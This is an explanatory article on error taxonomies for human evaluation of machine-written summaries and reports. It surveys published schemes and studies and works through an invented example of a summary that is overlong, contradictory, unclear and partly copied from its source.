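# Error taxonomies for human evaluation of machine-written long text: overlength, contradiction, unclarity and verbatim copying

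## What an error taxonomy adds to ratings and preferences

An error taxonomy is a fixed list of kinds of failure, each with a name and a definition, that people use to mark what is wrong in a machine-written text. Evaluators have long used such lists for machine translation, and now also use them for the summaries, research reports and technical write-ups that language models produce. Because several readers work from the same list, an evaluator can add up their marks to compare models or to find the mistake a model makes most often.

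The source is the text, or set of texts, that a summary or report is supposed to represent. An annotator is a person who reads the machine's text and marks errors in it. Each marked stretch of words is called a span. The annotator gives each span an error category from the taxonomy and often a severity. The severity is a judgment of how much harm the error does, usually minor, major or critical.

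Take an invented example. A research team has built a classifier, a program that sorts medical scans into classes such as healthy and diseased, and writes this note about it:

We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans from two hospitals. Accuracy was 91% at hospital A and 78% at hospital B. The drop may come from different scanners. We have not tested a third hospital.

Someone asks a language model to summarise the note in at most 25 words. The model delivers 33:

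> We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans. It reached 91% at both hospitals. Various factors may affect performance. The drop may come from different scanners. Overall, these results show how the classifier performed.

### Rating, preference and error marking

An evaluator can ask readers to judge this summary in three common ways. The first is to ask for an overall rating, a single number that is often from 1 to 5. The second is to ask whether they prefer this summary or a competing one. The third is to give them the source and an error taxonomy, and ask them to mark the span and category of every error.

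Ratings and preferences are quick to collect, but they don't record the reader's reasons. A hurried reader could well give the invented summary a 4, because its sentences are grammatical and on topic and the 91% sounds precise. The same reader might still prefer it to a fifteen-word summary that reports only the two accuracies, because the longer text at least offers some explanation.

An annotator working from a taxonomy would mark four errors. Overlength is text beyond what the task or the stated limit calls for, such as the empty last sentence, and cutting it brings the summary to exactly 25 words. Contradiction is a statement that cannot be true if the source is true, such as the claim of 91% at both hospitals. Unclarity is wording that leaves the intended reader unable to tell what the writer is claiming, such as "various factors", which does not specify which factors or whether they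 help or hurt. Verbatim copying is reuse of the source's wording where the task calls for rewording, condensing or quotation marks, such as the sentence about scanners, which the model copied in full.

Annotators can also grade each marked error by severity. The annotator instructions in *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a work on judging translations, use "minor" for wording that could be better or more natural and "major" for errors that seriously change the meaning, make the text hard to read or make it less usable. Under these definitions, the false 91% is major, because a reader would believe that the classifier works equally well everywhere, and the padding at the end is minor. A rating of 4 doesn't record these errors or how severe each one is.

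### What an overall score leaves out

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how much of this information an overall rating retains. It used 900 texts, made up of news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models of that time wrote most of them, and the rest were human-written references. One group of crowdworkers answered yes or no to ten questions about each text, which asked whether it was harmful, contained faulty grammar, stepped outside what a chatbot can do, repeated itself, refused a reasonable request, ignored instructions on format or length, wandered off topic, stated something false, misrepresented the material in the request, or contradicted itself. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

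The researchers then used lasso regression to fit a linear model that predicts a text's rating as a baseline minus a penalty for each error present. Lasso sets a penalty to zero when it improves the prediction too little. Six of the ten errors kept a penalty, and refusal had the largest. False statements and misrepresentation of the request, the errors that matter most in a summary, had much smaller penalties. The other four errors occurred in fewer than 1% of the texts, so their zero penalties are weak evidence about whether readers mind them.

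Two of the models, MPT 30B and Falcon 40B, make the loss concrete. Readers who had seen no list of errors rated them almost equal:

| | Falcon 40B | MPT 30B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rating, readers without the error list | 3.79 | 3.76 |
| Overall rating, readers who had first checked for errors | 3.66 | 3.77 |
| Misrepresents the request (% of texts) | 8.06 | 3.06 |
| Off topic (%) | 6.94 | 2.22 |
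| Ignores format or length instructions (%) | 5.00 | 1.11 |
| Repeats itself (%) | 2.22 | 0.28 |
| False statement (%) | 4.17 | 5.56 |

Falcon misrepresented its material more than twice as often, and MPT made slightly more false statements. Both facts would matter to someone choosing a model to summarise documents, but the ratings of 3.79 and 3.76 don't show either. The samples are small, and individual percentages could change if the study were repeated. Still, the order of the two models flipped among readers who answered the error questions before giving their rating. Hosking and colleagues describe this as priming. Those readers' overall ratings followed the listed errors more closely than the ratings of readers who had never seen the list. An evaluator who collects both kinds of judgment from the same people should expect one to influence the other.

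An annotator's general impression of a text also colours which errors they mark in it. As a check, the researchers paired some texts with the wrong request. The mismatch makes a text off topic, but it cannot make its statements less true or its sentences less consistent with one another. Crowdworkers still marked more false statements and self-contradictions in these texts.

All the models in that experiment are long obsolete, and today's make fewer crude mistakes. But newer evidence on what people reward, some of it directly relevant to long text, is consistent with its results. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers earlier results from several collections of human preferences in which annotators tended to pick the longer of two answers. In the 2023 experiment, too, ratings rose with length until repetition set in. Preference votes can therefore go to the padded text, which is a problem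 for anyone concerned about overlength.

Citations sway voters in a similar way. *Search Arena* (2025) collected votes on pairs of answers from models that search the web, and estimated how much each citation contributed to an answer's chance of winning. Irrelevant citations helped almost as much as citations that supported their claims, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29, while citations that contradicted the claim made no significant difference. These effects vary with who votes and on what. On *SciArena* (2025), a voting platform for questions about scientific literature, users did favour citations that matched the claims beside them, and length swayed them less than half as strongly as it swayed voters on Search Arena.

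Annotators usually prefer the more accurate of two answers, but less reliably than one would hope. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one of two long answers without changing its style. Excluding ties, human annotators chose the more accurate answer 76.83% of the time.

Asking people beforehand what they value does not fix this. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people had rated in late 2023, after first stating how much seven qualities mattered to them. They gave factual accuracy an average importance of 88.7 out of 100, second only to helpfulness. Yet length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey had not asked about, predicted the ratings at least as well as text measures built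 to match the seven qualities. Those measures may be partly to blame, since people who valued a quality did favour models that others perceived as strong on it. Concrete complaints did carry over into the ratings, as people who had written that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight. The case for error marking is largely that specific remarks about specific faults are more informative than general priorities.

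### When experts see the fault and the scale does not

Hiring experts and replacing the overall rating with several narrower ones is a natural but limited remedy, as the results of *IndoNutriQA* (Fatyanosa, Erliana and colleagues, 2026) show. The benchmark contains questions about Indonesian patients' nutrition records. A registered dietitian and two nutritionists scored 50 machine answers from 1 to 5 on factuality, completeness and clinical safety, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They could also comment in their own words, and left 53 notes on 37 of the answers. The researchers later sorted these notes into nine categories of error.

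In four answers, the experts noted degenerate text, either repetition or boilerplate and table markup that had leaked into the answer. These answers still averaged 4.40 for factuality, 4.20 for completeness and 4.40 for safety, because none of the three scales measured the defects the experts had noticed. Repeating a sentence five times, for example, does not make it less factual. Fatyanosa and colleagues attribute the high scores to the design of the scoring scheme. These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, since there were only four, the notes were optional, and one rater wrote 36 of the 53. But they show that ratings of three qualities do not measure a fourth, however good the rater.

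The notes also show a difference that the scores blur. Three answers contradicted the patient's data, and the experts gave them an average of 2.00 for factuality. Five answers contained unsupported statements, which the source neither supports nor contradicts, and these averaged 4.17. Two of the five had serious additions. One, for instance, claimed a trend of weight loss for a patient whose record had no weight history. A clinician would want to know about that claim but couldn't identify it from the average score.

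### Confident wording misleads annotators too

Error marking also has weaknesses, and Hosking and colleagues documented a serious one. In a second experiment, they had models write 1,500 texts under hidden instructions that changed the tone, so that some sounded authoritative and others hesitant. Crowdworkers again marked errors. The three researchers then marked a subset of 300 texts for each type of error more carefully, to estimate the true rate.

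| Tone of the text | False statements marked by crowdworkers | False statements marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

These figures leave out texts that refused the request. Crowdworkers missed most false statements even in texts of normal tone, and about nine in ten in assertive texts. They also marked the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The pattern was the same for misrepresentation of the request, which crowdworkers marked in 2.6% of assertive texts and the researchers in 19.3%. The researchers knew what they were looking for and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased, but the gap of 22 percentage points on false statements is large enough to remain even if that bias was considerable.

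A taxonomy does not by itself make people check facts. The instructions told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the pay was 60 pence for a pair of texts. Since median earnings across the experiments exceeded £13 an hour, a typical annotator probably spent under three minutes on two texts and seven questions, which leaves little time to look anything up. Ratings are no better here, since readers rated a text higher the more assertive it seemed (a correlation of 0.68). But error marks can be audited. The researchers could go back to the same texts with the same question and find out how much the crowd had missed, whereas there is no comparable way to show that a rating of 4 should have been a 3.

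### Where error marking comes from

Error taxonomies developed in translation, where agencies and researchers needed to identify what was wrong with a translation as well as judge how good it was. *CHORUS* (2026), a work on tools for professional translators, lists several, including the LISA QA Model, SAE J2450 and the Dynamic Quality Framework. The most influential in research is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a hierarchy of translation errors that users adapt to their own purposes. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) argues for MQM on the grounds that any rating of a translation already depends on noticing errors, so raters may as well record the errors and derive the rating from them.

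They had professional translators mark errors in the output of ten systems, including human translators, for each of two language pairs from a 2020 translation competition. The competition's own ratings had placed one of the three human translations from English into German last of the ten, but error marking ranked all three above the machines. Much of that improvement came from using professionals, since other professional translators who gave plain ratings from 0 to 6 produced almost the same order. Error marking also showed developers where to work. The gap in accuracy errors between the best human translation into German and the best machine translation was nearly three times the gap in fluency errors. *Error Span Annotation* reports that MQM also distinguished between translation systems that simple scores had put in a single group.

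A second line of work concerns text that programs generate from data, such as match reports from sports statistics. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked three annotators to mark and correct every inaccuracy in 21 machine-written basketball reports, which averaged 289 words. The annotators marked 418 errors, about 20 per report, including 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names. A rating of "rather inaccurate" would have been correct but little help to anyone trying to fix the system. The annotation cost about 30 dollars per report in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time for each.

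Cost may be one reason why error analysis spread slowly. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021), van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues looked for error analyses in the papers of three text generation conferences, held in 2010, 2015 and 2020. They defined an error analysis as identifying errors in the output, sorting them into categories and reporting how often each occurred. Of the 71 papers that presented a system and could have included one, five did: none in 2010, one in 2015 and four in 2020. More than half of the 71 mentioned no errors at all. Van Miltenburg and colleagues had planned to compile a general taxonomy of errors from this literature, but had to drop the plan because the published papers described too few errors.

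## Choosing the error categories

An evaluator can either adopt a published scheme of error categories or build one by reading a sample of the texts, noting every problem in plain words, and sorting the notes into categories.

Adopting an existing scheme saves work, because the definitions and examples are already written, and it lets the evaluator compare new counts with published ones. But its designers had other texts in mind, and usually weaker models. Schemes from around 2020, for instance, tend to include a category for faulty grammar. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), the specialists associated grammatical errors and missing words with human writers, and took a lack of mistakes as a sign that a model had written the summary. The errors they attributed to models included wrongly presenting a summary as a systematic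 review, which few general schemes would list.

Reading the outputs reveals such errors. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists mistakes that recent models made when summarising research. One GPT summary named Claude as the model closest to human-written references, when its source had reported GPT. A Kimi summary said GPT and Claude were nearly identical in style, when its source had only commented on model families in general. Older definitions cover both cases, since the GPT summary contradicts its source and the Kimi summary adds an unsupported detail. Reading outputs can therefore confirm existing categories as well as add new ones.

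Categories drawn from notes often overlap. *Real-World Summarization* (2025), a study of machine-written hotel highlights, sorted errors into incorrect, misleading and non-checkable. An incorrect statement is usually misleading too, so annotators must guess which label the evaluator wants. In one comparison, the overlap between two human annotators' marks scored 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, and only 0.20 when the categories also had to match. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a list built with scholars, dropped "misleading" because it is a consequence of many different errors.

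Language models can also choose poor error categories. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), GPT-4o produced one category for answers that differ from the reference answer only in format or wording, which is hardly an error. Another category covered any answer with a different meaning from the reference, so it included most of the errors in a separate category for wrong names and details.

### SCARECROW

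Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, combined the two methods. They started from linguistic analysis and from errors they had seen in machine text, then revised the list in pilot studies in which 30 crowdworkers annotated 60 paragraphs. Ordinary readers had to be able to learn the list in one or two hours. The resulting scheme, SCARECROW, has ten categories in three groups. The last column below gives the trend from GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), through two models with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 (175 billion), to human-written news.

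| Group | Category | What annotators mark | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors | Grammar and Usage | Missing, extra, wrong or misplaced words | No further gain at GPT-3 |
| | Off-Prompt | Text that is unrelated to the prompt or contradicts it | No further gain at GPT-3 |
| | Redundant | Repeated words, ideas or topics | Rose in larger models, low in human text |
| | Self-Contradiction | Text that contradicts itself | Rose in larger models, low in human text |
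| | Incoherent | Confusing text that fits no other category | Fell |
| Factual errors | Bad Math | Wrong sums or conversions | No further gain at GPT-3 |
| | Encyclopedic | Facts that the annotator knows to be wrong | Fell |
| | Commonsense | Violations of a basic understanding of the world | Fell |
| Reader issues | Needs Google | Claims that a reader would have to look up | Highest in human text |
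| | Technical Jargon | Terms that require expertise | Highest in human text |

Dou and colleagues gave a model the first sentence of a news article and had it write the next paragraph. They used the article's own continuation for comparison. Annotators did not know who had written the paragraph. They selected the smallest stretch of words that contained a problem, gave it exactly one category and a severity from 1 to 3, and explained the problem in their own words. For repetition and self-contradiction, they also marked the antecedent, the earlier passage being repeated or contradicted. Pilots showed that single workers miss many errors but are usually right about the ones they mark, so ten workers annotated each paragraph. Annotators marked more than 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs.

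The trends describe older models, but they show how the count in one category can depend on another. GPT-2 Small contradicted itself less than most of the larger models, and Dou and colleagues suggest this was because its text was too incoherent to make a point and then contradict it. A low count of contradictions is a good sign only if the text makes comprehensible claims.

In the same study, GPT-3 with its best settings drew about as few error marks as human-written news. One of the researchers carefully checked 160 of these marks and estimated that 48% of those on GPT-3's text were legitimate, against 9% of those on the human articles. This was one person's judgment, but it suggests that a long list of categories leads annotators to mark errors that aren't there when a text has few real ones. This is a concern for evaluating today's models, which write far better than GPT-3 did.

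### HaluQuestQA

Crowdworkers can say that a claim needs checking, but experts can often say whether it is wrong. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, therefore hired three experts in each of seven fields, from physics to law. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, has 698 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Each comes with the highest-voted human answer and an answer by GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. The experts marked about 1,800 spans and gave a reason for each, using five categories:

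- Question misconception: a false assumption in the question itself.
- Factuality: a statement in the answer that is factually incorrect.
- Relevance: material that an annotator could delete without harming the answer.
- Completeness: missing information, or a passage with too little detail.
- References: examples, analogies and links, with a note on whether they help.

The researchers scored answers by the share of sentences without an error or, for the last category, the share of references without one. Human and GPT-4 answers both did well on factuality and relevance but badly on completeness and references, and GPT-4 invented web links. An evaluator who looked only for false or irrelevant statements would have missed the main weaknesses of these answers.

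Not every mark in this scheme is a fault in the answer, however. About 40% of the questions in technology and economics rested on a misconception, which is not the answer writer's fault, and Sachdeva and colleagues left that category out of the overall score. The references category also includes helpful examples, so adding up all the marked spans would count good analogies as errors.

### An attempt at consensus

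Researchers have tried to merge the many lists in use. *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text* (Huidrom and Belz, 2023) combines 15 schemes, ten from machine translation, two from summarisation, two from generating text from data, and one from summarising computer code. Huidrom and Belz covered only errors of content, so they removed errors of form, such as grammar and style. They also removed categories specific to one task, then merged the rest in two rounds, first into a tree of 40 categories and then into one of 15 categories.

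Agreement was strong only at the top level of the tree, which has three kinds of mismatch between source and text. An annotator can fix an omission by adding something, an addition by removing something, and a substitution by replacing something. Huidrom and Belz also separated out properties that can apply to any error, such as its severity or whether it concerns a number or a name. This keeps the list short, because "minor omission" and "major omission" don't need separate categories.

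At lower levels, the schemes conflict. Some use different names for the same fault, such as "extra words" and "hallucination", while others use the same name for different faults. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (Huang, Cui et al., 2020) introduced the summarisation scheme PolyTope. It defines an addition as unnecessary material from the source, whereas the consensus taxonomy defines it as material that is not in the source. Some schemes also classify errors by a different criterion. Thomson and Reiter's "incorrect number" appears under omission, addition and substitution because it describes what is wrong without specifying how the error arose.

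Many error schemes cannot be compared. In her thesis, *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, Huidrom (2025) surveyed 22 papers with error schemes and found that 11 named error types without defining them. Only two had compatible definitions, and those shared a first author.

Huidrom and Belz published their taxonomy without having tested it. When Huidrom later used its top level to annotate the output of 15 data-to-text systems, she dropped substitution because early trials showed that it was too hard to mark reliably, leaving omission, addition and repetition. Read literally, the definitions of omission and addition exclude facts that the system expressed incorrectly, so these errors no longer had a category. Under the step-by-step instructions, however, annotators had to mark any phrase without a match in the source as an addition. An evaluator who removes a category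 should decide where its errors will go and write that into the definitions.

### Where the four errors appear in published schemes

The four errors in the invented summary of the classifier note (overlength, contradiction, unclarity and verbatim copying) are not a standard set. The table shows where they fall in the schemes above and in FRANK, a typology of factual errors in news summaries (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021, *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*). It also has a column for omission.

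| Scheme | Overlength | Contradiction | Unclarity | Verbatim copying | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCARECROW | Redundant (repetition only) | Off-Prompt (against the prompt) | Incoherent, Technical Jargon | None | None |
| HaluQuestQA | Relevance | None (nearest: Factuality) | None | None | Completeness |
| Huidrom and Belz | Duplication (verbatim repeats only) | Substitution | None | Should Not Be Verbatim | Omission |
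| PolyTope | Addition, Duplication | Inaccuracy Intrinsic, Positive-Negative Aspect | None | None | Omission |
| FRANK | None | Relation, Entity, Circumstance and Discourse Link errors | Coreference and Grammatical errors | None | None |

The matches are approximate. SCARECROW's Redundant, for example, would not cover an empty closing sentence that repeats nothing. Copying is the hardest category to find. Its one entry seems to be based largely on translation errors, typically a word left in the original language. However, an error analysis in *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) treated copying as a main type of error in summaries, under the name "low abstractiveness", after older models had copied long phrases and whole sentences.

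### What the four categories leave out

The most important gap is omission. The invented summary never mentions that the team has not tested a third hospital, and none of the four categories covers that. The limit of 25 words is no excuse, since this version has exactly 25:

A classifier trained on 12,000 scans reached 91% accuracy at one hospital but 78% at another, perhaps because of scanner differences. It has not been tested at a third hospital.

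The model tried to report the accuracy at hospital B and got it wrong, so under Huidrom and Belz's definitions the error is a substitution, and the missing 78% is not also counted as an omission. This rule prevents an annotator from counting one mistake twice.

Without a category for omission, an empty summary would count as error-free. Evaluators therefore need omission as a fifth category when they compare texts of different lengths, and when readers will rely on the text without opening the source. Omissions are also common, making up 289 of the 622 errors in Huidrom's data-to-text study. That task required the systems to convey everything in the source, whereas a summary is supposed to leave things out. For summaries, the evaluator must decide beforehand which content is important, for example by listing the individual key facts that a good summary should contain.

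Omissions are awkward to mark because there are no words to select. Huidrom and Belz put an empty span where the content should have been and link it to the passage in the source. Sachdeva and colleagues let experts attach the mark to the whole answer. The link to the source is more useful for later analysis because it identifies the missing content.

The four categories also miss false statements about things the source doesn't mention. Suppose the summary had added that X-rays were discovered in 1950. The date is wrong by 55 years, but the sentence doesn't contradict the note about the classifier, which doesn't mention the discovery. *Evaluating the Factuality of Zero-shot Summarizers Across Varied Domains* (2024) had annotators mark every sentence with information that the source did not support, then categorise the errors in a second round. The categories separated misrepresented source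 material, outside information that annotators could confirm with an internet search, and outside information that they could not. This distinction matters if readers will act on the text, because a true addition may be harmless or even helpful.

A source can also be wrong. The headache specialists warned against repeating a source's errors and against including doses that researchers had tried but regulators had not approved. A faithful summary could do both. An evaluator in medicine or law may therefore need a category for errors of fact, judged by someone who knows the field.

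### Rules for overlapping categories

Some passages will fit two categories, however good the definitions are. SCARECROW allows one category per span but lets spans overlap. FRANK's annotators judged whole sentences and could give a sentence several labels. *Sound Natural* (2020), a study of rephrased messages for voice assistants, kept only the most prominent error in each output.

Using a single label per text is simple but records only the worst fault, and annotators may disagree about which fault that is. Allowing unlimited labels inflates the error count wherever categories overlap. *Can We Trust the Performance Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2024) reproduces the seven error types of TofuEval, a set of annotated summaries. One type covers a mismatch in tense or modality, and another covers a subtle shift in meaning. If a summary changed "may come from different scanners"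 to "comes from different scanners", both would apply to the same changed verb.

A workable compromise is one label per repair. If one correction would fix everything that is wrong with a span, it gets one label, and if it needs two independent corrections, it gets two. To choose the label, annotators can go through the same questions in the same order and stop at the first that identifies a fault:

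1. Can the intended reader tell what the words claim? If not, the error is unclarity.
2. Can the claim be true if the source is true? If not, it is a contradiction.
3. Does the source support the claim? If not, it is an unsupported statement, provided that the list includes that category.
4. Do the words repeat the source's wording where the task calls for rewording? If so, it is verbatim copying.
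5. Would the text lose anything that the task calls for if the words were gone? If not, it is overlength.

Evaluators check for clarity first because they can't compare a claim with the source until they understand it. They check for overlength last because otherwise an unnecessary false sentence would count only as padding. A different order might also be reasonable, but the order has to stay the same for every model in a comparison.

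The first sentence of the invented summary, "We trained a classifier on 12,000 scans", is clear, true and necessary. But it copies seven consecutive words from the source, so the guidelines need a threshold for copying. It passes if only complete sentences count. "It reached 91% at both hospitals" is clear but cannot be true, so it is a contradiction. "Various factors may affect performance" fails the first question, so it is unclear. It is arguably also padding, and would count as overlength if the question about padding came first. The closing sentence passes the first four questions and fails the last.

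The remaining sentence is "The drop may come from different scanners". According to the summary, accuracy was 91% at both hospitals, so "the drop" refers to nothing. Under a strict reading of the first question, this is unclarity. In FRANK it would be a coreference error, the category for pronouns and other references with a wrong antecedent or none. But the sentence is clear in the source, and it became puzzling only because the model got the sentence about accuracy wrong.

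Such knock-on errors need their own rule. Before labelling a span, the annotator asks whether correcting the earlier error would remove the problem. Here it would, because "the drop" makes sense again once 91% and 78% are restored. The annotator links the puzzling phrase to the false 91%, much as SCARECROW's annotators link a contradiction to its antecedent, and doesn't count it as a new error. The annotator then goes through the questions again as if the correction had been made, and reaches the fourth, because the model copied the sentence in full. The summary thus has one contradiction and one case of copying, but no unclarity. An evaluator who wants to measure the reader's trouble instead of the model's mistakes could also count the knock-on error, or rate the false 91% more severely because of it.

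### The "other" box

Every list should also have an "other" category with room for a comment. In FRANK's annotations, this category held about 1% of the errors, which Pagnoni and colleagues took as evidence that their typology was complete. *BUMP* (2022) tested a similar list by asking people to insert one error of any kind into a summary, and the vast majority of the errors fitted the list.

A small "other" category is reassuring only about the kinds of error that annotators were asked to find. FRANK's annotators looked for factual errors, so padding could not turn up under "other". A fallback category can also hide gaps in the list. SCARECROW's Incoherent category takes any confusing text that fits nowhere else, so a rise in it might mean that the list lacks a category for a new fault. It helps to check the share of errors under "other" for each model separately. If it is 2% for an older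 model and 15% for a newer one, the list covers the older model's errors better. If several comments under "other" describe the same fault, that is reason enough to give it a category, and the annotators should then recheck the texts they have already marked.

Merging a category into "other" because it was rare in someone else's data is a mistake. *FRSUM* (2022) folded FRANK's coreference, discourse-link and grammatical errors into "other" because they were rare in generated summaries, and *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) discarded discourse errors as uncommon. But one of FRANK's two sets of summaries consisted of single sentences, in which errors between sentences cannot occur. In the other, where summaries averaged three sentences, coreference was one of the two most frequent error types, and errors between sentences made up a larger share of the better models' mistakes.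 A report of several pages has many more places where a phrase like "the drop" can lack a clear antecedent.

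## Marking excess length

Overlength covers four faults that need different treatment. A text can exceed the task's length limit, repeat itself, include true material its reader doesn't need, or contain filler, which is wording without information. The invented summary of the classifier note runs eight words over its limit and ends with a sentence of filler.

A program can count words and find sentences repeated word for word, but a reader has to notice when two differently worded sentences make the same point or when a sentence adds no information. Unimportant material is the hardest to identify, because importance depends on who will read the text and why.

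An evaluator should record an overrun once for the whole text and have annotators mark spans for the other three faults, because a 33-word summary may contain no padding and a 25-word summary may be half padding. In the invented summary, deleting the closing sentence fixes both the overrun and the filler without losing any facts, so they count as one error in the total under the rule of one label per repair.

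For individual spans, the annotator asks the deletion question at the end of the earlier checklist and marks the longest stretch that could be deleted without loss. For repetition, the annotator marks the later passage and links it to the earlier one, as SCARECROW's annotators did. The guidelines should exempt repetition that serves a purpose, such as the summary at the top of a long report.

### Counting words against a limit

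*LIFEBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines a text's length deviation as the delivered length minus the requested length, divided by the requested length. For the invented summary this gives (33 − 25) / 25 = 0.32, or 32% over. *LIFEBench* then converts the deviation into a score from 0 to 100. When the task sets an exact target, a text that is too long scores 100 × e^(−2 × deviation), and one that is too short scores 100 × e^(5 × deviation), where the deviation is negative. If 25 words were an exact target instead of a maximum, the 33-word summary would score 53, while a 17-word summary, which is equally far off, would score 20.

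Zhang and colleagues penalise excess text more mildly because a reader can delete it. This reasoning is fair for one unneeded sentence, but readers of a long report have to read all of it to find out which parts they didn't need.

Scores also depend on the kind of limit. Of the 26 models in that study, only three scored 60 or more when asked for an exact length, but 19 scored above 90 when asked for "at most" a given number of words. A model can meet a maximum by writing very little, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that it controls its length.

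In 2024, text that was too short was a more conspicuous problem than text that was too long. In *HelloBench*, Que, Duan and colleagues (2024) asked models to write stories, essays and screenplays of at least a given length. The table shows the average number of words three of the models wrote.

| Requested minimum | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LongWriter-GLM4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,636 | 2,380 | 3,351 |
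| 4,000 | 1,949 | 3,846 | 5,279 |
| 8,000 | 1,613 | 5,471 | 8,037 |
| 16,000 | 1,368 | 5,549 | 10,010 |

GPT-4o wrote less when asked for 16,000 words than when asked for 2,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have reached 16,000 words because its output was limited to 8,192 tokens (words or word fragments). LongWriter, a small model tuned for long output, came closest. But Que and colleagues found severe repetition in the output of models tuned this way, so meeting a length target can itself produce overlength.

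Newer models still miss length targets, but now they often overshoot. For *StoryScope* (2026), five models each wrote more than 10,000 stories to approximate word counts, with a median target of 5,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came within 10% of the target in 38.4% of its stories, and GPT-5.4 in only 9.6%. GPT-5.4's typical story missed by 40%, but its average was only 409 words over because long and short stories cancelled each other out. Evaluators should therefore report the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction, and the share of texts over the limit.

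*MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, limited briefs to 3,000 words. Claude Opus 5 exceeded the limit in 27 of 30 briefs and GPT-6 Astra in none of 50. Developers differ less than this suggests, since two OpenAI models also diverged: GPT-5.6 Luna went over in 17 of 30 briefs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. The evaluators cut every overlong brief at 3,000 words before grading it, so important points beyond the limit earned nothing. This rule is harsh but realistic for forms and journals that enforce their limits.

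### Finding unimportant material with key facts

A word count cannot identify true but unimportant material. For this, evaluators check the summary against a list of the source's key facts. Song, Su and colleagues (2024), in *FineSurE*, set out the version that later studies adopted:

1. List the key facts of the source, each as a short sentence with at most two or three entities, such as people, places or numbers.
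2. For each key fact, find every sentence of the summary from which a reader could infer it.
3. Divide the number of key facts with at least one such sentence by the number of all key facts. This is completeness.
4. Divide the number of summary sentences that convey at least one key fact by the number of all summary sentences. This is conciseness.

Completeness measures how much important content a summary leaves out, while conciseness measures how much unnecessary content it includes. The evaluator should list the important points before reading any summary, or else the summaries will influence which points are on the list.

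The classifier note has five plausible key facts: (1) the team trained a classifier on 12,000 scans, (2) accuracy was 91% at one hospital, (3) it was 78% at the other, (4) different scanners may explain the drop, and (5) the team has not tested a third hospital. In the invented summary, the first sentence conveys the training on 12,000 scans, the second the 91% at one hospital, and the fourth the possible role of scanners. "Various factors may affect performance" and the closing sentence convey no key fact.

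| Version of the summary | Words | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| As delivered | 33 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Without the closing sentence | 25 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Also without "Various factors may affect performance" | 20 | 3/5 = 60% | 3/3 = 100% |
| The accurate 25-word version given earlier | 25 | 5/5 = 100% | 2/2 = 100% |

The 20-word version is concise but still gives the figure of 91% for both hospitals, so annotators need to check accuracy separately from conciseness.

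Because the formula counts whole sentences, it also fails to penalize repetition or padding within a sentence. If the model had joined its closing sentence to the one about scanners with an "and", conciseness would have risen from 60% to 75% with no change in content. If it had stated the 91% in two sentences, both would convey a key fact, so the repetition would raise the score. Annotators who use key facts should therefore still mark both problems by hand.

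### What the key-fact studies found

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 2,025 summaries in *UniSumEval*. They had nine models summarise 25 texts from each of nine domains, including news, medical papers, meetings and science fiction. They chose texts that had led at least one model to invent something. GPT-4-turbo drafted the key facts, other models filtered them, and three people checked each remaining candidate, accepting 2,509 of 2,673. The checkers could only accept or reject candidates, so they could not add facts the models had missed.

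Three crowdworkers then judged each pairing of a key fact with a summary sentence. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 0.80 for how-to articles to 0.41 for medical papers.

GPT-4-turbo had the best averages, with 66.3% completeness and 85.5% conciseness. The other models ranked differently on the two measures. Mixtral covered more key facts than Claude 2.1 (63.5% against 50.4%) but wrote more surplus sentences (75.6% conciseness against 80.3%). Among texts other than dialogues, average completeness fell from 67.0% for short sources to 31.7% for long ones, and conciseness fell from 86.4% to 67.7%.

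The 2025 successor, MSumBench, changed how evaluators choose key facts. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, drew up categories of important content for each of six domains. For meetings, these were opinions, reports, decisions, proposals and factual information. Two specialists compared the resulting lists with lists made by the UniSumEval method and preferred the newer ones 75% of the time. Eight models then summarised 25 documents from each domain, and seven of them also summarised Chinese translations. These are the English results:

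| Model | Completeness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.7% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 50.9% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.0% | 78.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.1% | 73.7% |
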